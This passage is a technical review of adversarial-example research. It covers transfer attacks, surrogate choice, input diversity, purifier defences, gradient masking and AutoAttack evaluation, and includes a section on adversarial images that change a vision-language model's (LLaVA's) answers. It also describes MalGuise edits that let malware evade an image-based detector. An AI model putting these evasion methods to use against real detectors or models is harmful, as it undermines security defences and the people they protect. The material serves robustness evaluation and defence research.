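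### Training on several kinds of change

A defender who expects several kinds of change can put all of them into the training objective. Suppose that $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the sets of perturbations that each kind allows. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* considers training on the worst of them,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

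and training on their average,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\delta\in S_i} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Training on the worst case corresponds to facing an attacker who can choose any kind of attack. Training on the average also improves the network against kinds that are not currently the most damaging. Both require running an attack of each kind during training. With three kinds and seven steps per attack, each image needs 21 gradient computations instead of seven before the weights are updated.

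The networks became more broadly robust, but none matched the robustness of separate networks that each trained on a single kind of attack. On MNIST, training against L∞, L2 and L1 changes together (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes) gave only about 50% accuracy, which the paper attributes to gradient masking. The proven conflict between robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to shifts is one reason to expect such losses, since different attacks can require the network to ignore different features.

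Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training replaces the separate limits with one limit on how different the altered image looks, according to a measure meant to approximate human perception, in the hope of covering changes that nobody listed in advance. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it gave more even results than L∞ training, with 30.2% and 34.9% under the two norms. If an attacker can choose either norm, a network's accuracy is at most the lower of its two scores. Perceptual training's lower score (30.2%) is better than that of L∞ training (19.2%) but worse than that of plain L2 training (39.5%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to perceptual training, which was designed for a broader range of changes than these two norms cover.

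### Adversarial training compared with purification

In the table, the purifiers do far better than any adversarially trained network when the norm changes. DiffPure scores about 70% under both limits, and the difference between its two scores is within the sampling error, which is roughly four points either way with 512 test images. Lin and colleagues' purifier repeatedly shrinks the image, which averages out some of the perturbation, and then rebuilds it using a method designed to avoid restoring what was removed. Its average score across the two norms is 26.45 points higher than that of L2 training. Neither purifier learns from adversarial examples, so neither can become specific to a training norm.

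Lin and colleagues' other results make this advantage less certain. They compared AutoAttack with a 200-step PGD attack that averages 20 gradients per step to deal with a defence's randomness, using L∞ with ε = 8 for both. Adversarially trained networks performed more consistently across the two attacks than the purifiers did. AutoAttack can therefore greatly overstate a randomised purifier's robustness to an attack adapted to its randomness. The comparison between norms also used AutoAttack, so the 70% scores may overstate the purifiers' robustness under both norms. Repeating that comparison with averaged gradients could considerably reduce their lead over adversarial training.

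Lin and colleagues suggest that their defence, one of those compared here, is hard to attack because it has no fixed parameters and builds a new representation for each image. But earlier purifiers whose gradients were hard to compute still fell to attacks that approximated those gradients.

Purifiers also have drawbacks that robustness scores don't measure. An adversarially trained network took 0.002 seconds to process one CIFAR-10 image, while a diffusion purifier took 1.49 seconds and Lin and colleagues' method took 12.39 seconds. A diffusion purifier can also fail on images unlike its training data. When DiffPure used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier was only 38.09% accurate on unattacked CIFAR-100 images, because the diffusion model tends to turn every image into one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

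### Pixel changes and rewritten programs

Changing the kind of attack has an even clearer effect in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a detector that converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. New kinds of malware appear constantly, so the detector retrains each month on a small number of recent samples along with older ones.

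They attacked the detector with PGD and MalGuise. PGD uses the detector's weights to change every pixel of the program's image slightly, and the resulting image may not correspond to a program that still runs. MalGuise edits the program itself and uses only the detector's score. Each edit redirects a function call to a new section of the file, which contains instructions that do nothing, the original call and a jump back. The program behaves as before, but parts of its image change. MalGuise tries many such edits and keeps the ones that lower the score most, while the file grows by at most 5%.

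Li and colleagues trained some detectors against PGD and others against MalGuise, then tested all of them against both. To keep the comparison fair, they attacked only malware that every version of the detector caught without an attack. The table gives the percentage of this malware that escaped detection when attacked, averaged over five months and three threshold settings. It also gives the percentage of all malware that each version caught without an attack. For the PGD-trained detectors, it shows the most robust of three variants at each budget.

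| Training | Escaped under PGD, ε = 8 | Escaped under MalGuise | Caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD with ε = 2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD with ε = 8 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| MalGuise on recent samples | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise on recent and older samples | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training against PGD didn't reliably help against MalGuise. Between 10.2% and 15.0% of the malware escaped each of the six PGD-trained detectors, compared with 12.9% for the detector with no adversarial training. Results varied by roughly seven to fourteen percentage points from month to month, so the slightly lower rates for two of the PGD-trained detectors could easily be chance.

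The failure to protect against PGD is clear, because the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. The failure of PGD training to protect against MalGuise is less certain. MalGuise was fairly weak from the start, with only 12.9% escaping detection, so any benefit from the training would have been small and hard to measure. It may have been weak because the detector's network responds mainly to the overall pattern of the image and overlooks small local edits. MalGuise's success rate exceeded 90% against another detector, which reads the program's raw bytes, and a comparison there might give a clearer answer.

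The defence again weakened when the attack budget was larger than the one used in training. Under PGD, 3.2% of malware evaded the detector trained with ε = 2 when the attack used the same budget, but 75.9% evaded it at ε = 8.

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness belongs to "the model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone. This is right for their two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. MalGuise makes large changes in a few places, while PGD makes small changes everywhere, so training against PGD never covered the images that MalGuise produces. MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM stay within PGD's budget, so the malware results give no reason to doubt that robustness to PGD carries over to them.

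Since neither kind of training protects against both attacks, Li and colleagues propose running two detectors and raising an alarm if either flags a program as malware. An attacker would then have to fool both with the same program. Li and colleagues have not yet built this system. It could raise more false alarms, since two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless programs could together flag up to 2%.

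## How the surrogate and the attack's settings change the verdict

A test with transferred examples measures the surrogate $s$, the attack's settings $a$ and the target $f$ together. Call its success rate $r(s,a,f)$. To know the risk, a defender needs the highest rate that an attacker could reach with any available surrogate and settings,

$$R(f) = \max_{s,\,a}\; r(s,a,f).$$

Any single test gives a lower bound on $R(f)$. A low result may mean that the defence works, or that the surrogate or the settings were poorly suited to this target.

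The choice of software also affects an attack's measured success rate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Yuhang Jiang and Xiaojing Chen report MI-FGSM results from two public code libraries, with the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 as surrogate and the same undefended Swin-B as target. The success rate was 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with the other. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image pre-processing. If a team tested a network with the first library before adding a defence and with the second afterwards, it could measure a 26-point drop in the attack's success rate even if the defence had no effect.

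### Input diversity with two kinds of surrogate

Jiang and Chen varied only the surrogate and p, the probability of computing each gradient on a random copy of the image. They started from MI-FGSM with ε = 16 and ten steps, so p = 0 gives MI-FGSM and a higher p gives the combined attack. They made each copy by shrinking the image to 90–100% of its side length and padding it back to full size, whereas Xie and colleagues enlarged it.

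One surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the other was a ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues had trained with PGD at ε = 4. All four targets were undefended. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each target misclassified, including those it gets wrong without an attack.

| Surrogate | p | Inception v3 | ViT-B | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
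| Ordinary | 0 | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 | 58.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 65.7 |

Input diversity raised the average success rate by 14.6 points with the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 10.3 points with the adversarially trained one. Each change had the same direction for all four targets. As p rises from 0 to 1, the two success curves move apart like scissor blades, which explains the paper's title.

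The choice of surrogate mattered more than input diversity. The adversarially trained surrogate was the stronger of the two even with input diversity on. The same four undefended networks averaged 56.0% accuracy in the weakest of these tests and 24.0% in the strongest.

The pattern extends beyond MI-FGSM. Jiang and Chen added input diversity to ten attacks published between 2018 and 2024 and tested them on Swin-B. Success fell for all ten with the adversarially trained surrogate and rose for nine with the ordinary one. Because the attacks overlap in method and were tested with the same images and networks, Jiang and Chen estimate that the results carry only as much information as four or five independent tests. Only four of the ten falls were clearly different from zero on Swin-B, compared with nine on ConvNeXt-B.

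How strongly a surrogate was trained also makes a difference. Salman and colleagues had trained several copies of ResNet-50 with PGD, each at a different budget. With these as surrogates and Swin-B as the target, the success rates on 500 photographs were:

| Training budget of the surrogate | p = 0 | p = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
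| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Very light adversarial training of the surrogate more than doubled the success of MI-FGSM, but heavy training removed almost all of that gain. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers an explanation, deriving a lower bound on transfer that depends partly on how smooth the surrogate is and how closely its gradients match the target's. Stronger adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but can make its gradients less like the target's, so a small amount works best.

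With Swin-B as the target, input diversity became harmful at the lightest level of adversarial training. With ViT-B, it made no clear difference at the two lightest levels and became harmful at training budgets of 2 and above.

### Smaller images and defended targets

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and two undefended targets, input diversity at p = 1 lowered the attack's success rate from 29.1% to 20.7% with one adversarially trained surrogate and by 7.1 points with another. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it raised success by 3.9 points at p = 0.4 but by only half a point at p = 1, so a test at p = 1 alone would have missed the larger gain. At p = 0.5, a common choice, it raised success by between 2.1 and 3.9 points with four ordinary surrogates and lowered it by 3.6 and 4.3 points with the two adversarially trained ones.

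The pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, which Jiang and Chen had chosen in advance to test how far it extends. Across seven surrogates, the effect of input diversity ranged from −0.10 to +1.45 points, and the largest gain came from an adversarially trained surrogate. When they let the copies shrink to 60% of the original side length, two of the six adversarially trained surrogates showed a clear loss of at most 1.5 points each.

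Image size could explain the difference, since a 32 by 32 pixel image has less fine detail for resizing to distort. It could also be explained by the CIFAR-100 targets all being adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, input diversity weakened attacks from one adversarially trained surrogate by 6.8 points against an undefended VGG-16, but made almost no difference (+0.1) against an adversarially trained target.

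Jiang and Chen warn that leaving input diversity on with a robust surrogate makes a defence look better than it is. Their evidence supports this for undefended targets, but the loss in attack success mostly disappeared when the target was itself adversarially trained, which weakens the warning. It is an open question whether the loss would appear with a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier.

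### Displacement and noise

The proposed explanation is that resizing an image changes the direction of the gradient, which can weaken the attack whichever surrogate it uses, while averaging over random copies can remove noise from the gradient. Averaging helps with an ordinary network because its gradient varies a good deal when the pixels change slightly. An adversarially trained network's gradient is usually steady already, so random copies mainly add variation.

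Jiang and Chen measured how far averaging moves the gradient and whether it removes noise, using 15 ImageNet surrogates. Let $g$ be the gradient at the original image and $\bar g$ the average gradient over 20 random copies. The displacement, $\|\bar g - g\| / \|g\|$, was similar for both kinds of surrogate, averaging 0.98 for the six ordinary ones and 0.85 for the nine adversarially trained ones. They then divided the variance of $\bar g$ by the variance of a single gradient under tiny random pixel changes. The ratio was between 0.04 and 0.52 for the ordinary surrogates, so averaging removed noise. It was above 1 for eight of the nine adversarially trained surrogates, and reached 134.5 for one of them.

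In separate tests, resizing lowered success by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3 points on adversarially trained surrogates, but both raised it on ordinary surrogates.

A simple model shows how these effects could reverse the result. Suppose that the surrogate's gradient is a signal plus random noise, and that the signal is the direction that fools the target. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, $c$ the cosine similarity between the signal before and after resizing, and $k$ the noise that averaging leaves, relative to the signal that resizing leaves. The alignment of the attack with the useful direction is then

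$$A_{\text{without}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{with}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + k/\rho}} .$$

The measured $\rho$ was about 1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 37 for the adversarially trained one. With $c = 0.95$ and $k = 0.07$, close to the values in the paper's simulation, input diversity raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.92 for the ordinary model but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 for the adversarially trained one. Input diversity starts to lower the alignment when $\rho$ exceeds about 8.5.

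But those values of $c$ and $k$ are only illustrations. The measured values of $c$ ranged from 0.18 to 0.82. Jiang and Chen used measured values in a version of the model that allows for random copies to predict the effect on seven new surrogates. This version predicted harm for all seven and was right about two. So the model shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it happens for this reason.

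One surrogate also contradicts the simpler explanation that input diversity helps by averaging out noise in the gradient. The ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 8 has a noisy gradient, and averaging reduced its variance to 2.7% of the original, but input diversity still lowered the attack's success by 6.6 points.

Jiang and Chen separate their three claims according to the support for each:

| Claim | Direct support | Consistent, but open to other explanations | Open or contradicted |
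|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity helps ordinary surrogates and harms adversarially trained ones | Tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, ten attacks, surrogates of graded robustness | The effect is larger on ImageNet than on the smaller images | CIFAR-100, and robustness gained by other methods |
| Resizing displaces every gradient but removes noise only where there is some | Measured displacement and variance, and separate tests of resizing and shifting | Changes in frequency content and in alignment with the target's gradient | The model's assumption that resizing acts as a fixed linear operation, which real gradients violate |
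| A measurement on the surrogate predicts whether to use input diversity | Predictions for seven new ImageNet surrogates | Correlation between the measurement and the effect, mostly a gap between two groups | Failures on the CIFAR datasets and on one ImageNet surrogate |

### The gradient-consistency probe

The measurement in the third claim is local gradient consistency, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at five copies with random changes of at most 1 to each colour value. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment is a similar measure, but allows random changes across the whole budget. The rule switches input diversity off if a surrogate's average consistency exceeds 0.92, and otherwise sets p to 0.8.

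Jiang and Chen fixed the rule and recorded its predictions before attacking with seven new surrogates. The rule predicted the right direction for all seven, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Input diversity raised attack success by 9.8 to 23.3 points with the five ordinary surrogates and lowered it by 2.2 and 0.8 points with the two adversarially trained ones. Jiang and Chen kept a digital fingerprint of the predictions, but no outside party confirmed when they made it.

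The probe did worse elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 it was right for only three of seven surrogates, though there was little effect to predict. On CIFAR-10 it classed two of four ordinary networks as robust, which was right for ResNet-18, which input diversity harmed, but wrong for VGG-16. Applying the rule to each image instead of each surrogate lost 7.4 and 6.4 points on the two ordinary ImageNet networks closest to the threshold. It also failed on the ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 8, whose consistency was only 0.80.

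An attacker usually knows how the surrogate was trained and could switch input diversity off for adversarially trained networks. That rule and the probe were each right for 21 of the 27 combinations of surrogate and dataset. The probe may be useful for a downloaded network whose training is unknown, but Jiang and Chen did not test such a case.

### Defended classifiers as surrogates for one another

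If adversarially trained networks make good surrogates, breaking one defended system may help an attacker break others. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this using PGD without momentum or input diversity, so that any transfer would come from similarities between the systems and not from a specialised attack. The attacker had one surrogate and received no information from the target.

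The first tests used the usual budget of 16 on undefended targets. PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks on an average of 6.2% of the images. OPS, the best of the six specialised transfer attacks tested from that surrogate, reached 71.9%. Plain PGD from an adversarially trained Swin-B averaged 78.5% across four ordinary networks. The rate was highest on an ordinary Swin-B, which shares the surrogate's architecture, but it was still between 68.0% and 79.0% on the other three.

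Wang, Zheng and colleagues doubt that such high rates always show a shared weakness, because changes of up to 16 may damage the image enough to confuse many networks. They therefore prefer ε = 4, where OPS from the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged only 14.3%. At ε = 16, OPS produced a chosen wrong label on 11.7% of the images. A smaller budget and a specific label both make the attacker's task harder, so these lower rates don't prove that distortion caused the other errors. Testing with random noise of the same size would be a more direct check. Whatever the cause, a defender who claims robustness at ε = 16 must count every error within that budget.

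For their main tests, they used ε = 4 and 500 ImageNet-style photographs. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the target, PGD gave these success rates:

| Surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.4 |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B | 7.0 |
| Adversarially trained ViT-B | 7.4 |
| The target itself (white-box) | 32.2 |

The surrogate with the same architecture as the target did worst, with a success rate about 1% of the white-box rate, compared with 21% to 23% for the three adversarially trained surrogates. Djilani and colleagues also found gains from robust surrogates.

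The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for these classifiers. At ε = 4, PGD succeeded on an average of 5.8% of the images across all pairs of different adversarially trained networks, and on at most 13.6% for any pair. OPS did no better, averaging 5.9%. At ε = 16, OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%, so specialised design helps when the perturbation budget is larger.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. They swapped its image encoder, which turns a picture into a form the language model can use. Examples made with an ordinary encoder changed the answers of systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made with one robust encoder succeeded against the others 6.0% to 11.8% of the time.

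### A purifier as part of the surrogate

Purifiers gave much more striking results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight, each in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50: two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion-based methods, including DiffPure. The attacker put a different purifier in front of that classifier and computed PGD examples through both. One surrogate purifier was DDIM, a diffusion method that needed only three denoising steps here, so computing gradients through it was practical. The attack took 40 steps and averaged gradients over five runs at each step to allow for the purifier's randomness.

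The table gives success rates at ε = 4 for the six targets that are not simple filters.

| Target purifier | No surrogate purifier | Mean filter as surrogate | Noise and Gaussian filter as surrogate | DDIM as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 19.4 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 44.4 | 54.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
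| DCDefense | 6.0 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 91.2 |

An evaluator who used the mean filter would conclude that DiffPure stops more than 90% of the attacks. Replacing the filter with DDIM raises the success rate from 7.4% to 63.6%. Over all eight purifiers, the average is 79.5% with DDIM and 16.5% without any surrogate purifier. (The 80.4% in the paper also includes the classifier with no purifier.)

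A common adaptive attack, BPDA with averaged gradients, would also have been misleading, because it fooled DiffPure on only 15.8% of the images. BPDA relies on the purifier hardly changing the image. This is roughly true of JPEG and simple filters, but diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably.

The attack's settings also affected its success rate. With DDIM as the surrogate, the attack succeeded against DiffPure 49.0% of the time with one run per step, 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten. With the budget raised to 8, it succeeded 97.8% of the time, and at 16 it always succeeded.

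The surrogate and all the targets used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker knew its weights and lacked only the purifier. An attacker who didn't know the classifier would probably achieve lower rates, but these experiments can't show how much lower. The rates may also include errors that the purified systems would have made without an attack. The paper says that it used only images that every system classified correctly, yet it lists accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for the purified systems without an attack. Such errors can't account for most of the effect, because a targeted version of the attack at ε = 16 produced the chosen label on 66.0% of the images with DiffPure.

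Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to purifiers being sensitive to changes in the same parts of an image. They marked each colour value as sensitive (+1), smoothed (−1) or cleaned (0), and found positive cosine similarity between the maps of every pair of purifiers. This is weak evidence, since two maps that consist mostly of −1 have a positive similarity even if their sensitive areas differ. The success rates are better evidence of a shared weakness, but they cover only transfer within one family of defences, since the researchers did not test examples from adversarially trained classifiers on purifiers or the reverse.

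### Which transfer attack is strongest

Researchers often test a new defence with the attack that ranked highest in earlier work. That ranking may not hold for a different budget, dataset or target. The next table compares Jiang and Chen's results, with input diversity at p = 1.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary surrogate, no diversity | Ordinary surrogate, diversity | Adversarially trained surrogate, no diversity | Adversarially trained surrogate, diversity |
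|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 16 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 32.5 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 29.1 | 20.7 |

On ImageNet, the most successful attack at ε = 16 uses the adversarially trained surrogate without input diversity, while at ε = 4 it uses the ordinary surrogate with input diversity. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeed almost three times as often with the ordinary surrogate as with the adversarially trained one. The surrogate ensembles used in 2018 and 2019 had already changed how MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM ranked against each other.

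Which surrogate works best also depends on whether the target is defended. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 163 target networks, using another 18 as surrogates. They set ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 on ImageNet. Against undefended ImageNet targets, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 25 points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended surrogate beat the undefended ones by an average of 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

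Those differences are small in percentage points but can be large relative to the damage done by attacks from an undefended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing with only undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by up to a factor of 3.73. They also found that the defended surrogate's robustness mattered little, but it mattered a great deal in Jiang and Chen's tests on Swin-B at ε = 16.

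An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended can't be sure which surrogate to choose. Fenaux and colleagues analyse this as a game and conclude that a defender can sometimes gain by keeping the defence secret. An evaluator knows the target and can try both defended and undefended surrogates, so testing with only the usual undefended one gives the defence an advantage it may not have in use.

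Common benchmarks test attacks under equal conditions to make the comparison fair. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) implements more than 30 attacks in one framework for this purpose. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* similarly runs MI-FGSM with its usual settings of ε = 16, ten steps of 1.6 and μ = 1. An attacker, however, can choose the surrogate and settings that work best against a particular defence.

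## From tested attacks to a general claim

Papers that propose a defence often support a general claim of robustness with a table of failed attacks. How much more evidence four failures provide than one depends on whether the attacks could all have failed for the same reason.

### Attacks that fail together

FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM all follow the gradient of a network's loss. They differ only in where they compute it and how they add up the results. If the gradient points the wrong way, or comes from a surrogate that has little in common with the target, all four can fail at once.

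Suppose each of the four attacks fails on 20 of every 100 networks that do have adversarial examples. If the failures were independent, all four attacks would fail together on only 0.16 of every 100 networks. Now suppose 15 of the 20 failures come from masked gradients, which defeat all four attacks, and the other five differ from attack to attack. Each attack still fails on 20 of every 100 networks, but all four now fail together on at least 15.

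A truly robust network defeats every attack, so one failed attack is five times as likely on a robust network as on a vulnerable one. Four independent failures would be 625 times as likely. With the shared cause, four failures are at most 6.7 times as likely, so the last three attacks add almost no evidence of robustness beyond the first.

Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, provides an unusually clear example. Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which passes an error signal $\delta$ backwards through the network, from each layer to the one before it:

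$$\delta_l = \phi'(y_l)\, W_{l+1}^{\top}\, \delta_{l+1}.$$

Here $y_l$ is the signal at layer $l$, $\phi'$ is the slope of the layer's activation function, and $W_{l+1}$ holds the weights of the next layer. The same calculation, continued back to the pixels, gives an attacker the gradient. Neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way, because they know of no mechanism that would keep the backward connections equal to the forward ones. Feedback alignment is an alternative that replaces the true weights on the way back with random matrices $B$, which stay fixed throughout training:

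$$\delta_l = \phi'(y_l)\, B_{l+1}\, \delta_{l+1}.$$

Akrout trained small digit classifiers by both methods and attacked them with FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. The attacks on the network trained with feedback alignment used its random matrices to compute their gradients. On MNIST, this network's accuracy stayed near 97% under all three attacks at every ε from 0 to 1, while the ordinary network's fell to 0%. Akrout describes the result as "actual robustness".

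But the attacks did not use the gradient of the loss they were supposed to raise. The matrices $B$ are not used to classify an image, so a step in a direction computed from them may do little to change the label. Akrout cites earlier measurements on two larger networks, where the weight updates from feedback alignment were more than 80° from the true updates in most layers. A step at 80° to the right direction makes only 17% as much progress as a step of the same length along it.

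The network did have adversarial examples, because those computed on the ordinary network fooled it. A white-box attacker also knows the true weights and could use them in the backward pass, but Akrout does not report that test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, so 97% accuracy at that budget must mean that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. The three attacks therefore provide one piece of evidence about the random matrices rather than the network's robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy did fall under attack, though more slowly than for the ordinary network, so the random matrices seem to have misdirected the attacks less.

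Attacks can also fail together when they use the true gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 paper on machine learning and voting, reports attacks on a ResNet-20 at ε = 255, a budget that lets the attacker replace the whole image. Accuracy should have been 0%, but MI-FGSM left it at 16% in one test. Gradient masking also affected PGD and a more advanced version of it when they used the usual cross-entropy loss. The researchers concentrated on improving one of these attacks because they would have learned little from running several similar ones.

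Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend combining either I-FGSM or PGD, which are nearly identical, with a different kind of attack. The similarity between attacks matters only if none of them succeeds within the budget.

### Counting image by image

Even attacks that fail for different reasons can give a misleading result if the evaluator averages them. Suppose that three attacks are tried on the same ten images, all of which the network classifies correctly without an attack:

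| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1, 2 | 80% |
| MI-FGSM | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| DI-FGSM | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 50% |
| At least one of the three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The mean accuracy is 63%, and the best single attack leaves 50%. An attacker who can run all three needs only one of them to work on a given image, which leaves the network correct only on images 9 and 10, a combined accuracy of 20%. Adding a fourth attack that never fooled the network would raise the mean to 72.5% without any change to the network, while the combined accuracy would stay at 20%.

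Let $c_a(i)$ be 1 if the network is still correct on image $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ images and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

$$A(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} c_a(i) \;\le\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_a(i).$$

The middle term takes the worst attack for each image, and the right-hand term takes the single worst attack for all of them. Both are upper bounds on the robust accuracy $A(\varepsilon)$, and the middle term is at least as close to it. Carlini and colleagues recommend the middle term partly because it settles comparisons between defences. Otherwise, one paper can report that defence K beats defence L under one attack while another reports that L beats K under a different attack, and these conflicting results are of little use if one of the attacks is weak.

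*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) applies the same idea to attacks. It combines the results of many attacks into a curve showing the lowest accuracy any of them produced at each budget. An attack's score depends on the area between its own curve and this one, so beating a weak rival isn't enough to earn a good score.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to do this kind of counting without any tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks:

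- APGD with cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- APGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square, the random-patch attack that uses no gradients

APGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and then returns to the best image found so far. It carries over a quarter of the previous movement into each step, so AutoAttack, which includes APGD, already uses a form of momentum. Unlike standard MI-FGSM, APGD keeps the image with the highest loss instead of the last one.

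The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Let $z_i$ be the network's score for label $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct label $y$, then $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no label but can produce exactly this effect. Taking the sign of the gradient, as FGSM and MI-FGSM do, is no help once the value is zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide one difference between scores by another, so that any such multiplication cancels out:

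$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 79.7% of images correct with cross-entropy and 41.2% with the targeted version of this loss.

The next table shows AutoAttack's results for three CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8. The first is PGD training. The second, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so that tiny changes to the image make the output jump. The third, from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019), trains a network to keep its internal representations of different classes far apart. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

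| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Separated classes | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |

For PGD training, combining the attacks lowers accuracy by only 0.24 points more than the best single attack does. The ten-image example exaggerates the usual gap, and Carlini and colleagues also note that the best attack is often close to the per-image worst case. But it is hard to know in advance which attack that will be. FAB never fooled k-Winners-Take-All, but it did better than the other attacks on the network with separated classes, where Square was the weakest.

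Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components, and all but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than originally reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. But three of AutoAttack's four attacks use the target's gradients, so the four are not independent tests.

### Warning signs of masked gradients

Since related attacks can all fail for the same reason, an evaluator needs some way to notice it. Carlini and colleagues list several results that should not occur if the attacks work properly:

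- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate, or accuracy stays above chance when the budget is very large.
- An attack without gradients, such as random search, fools images that the gradient attacks missed.
- Examples from a surrogate fool the target more often than a white-box attack does.

Against k-Winners-Take-All, for example, Square left only 20.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 32.3% for the better version of APGD, although only APGD had access to the gradients.

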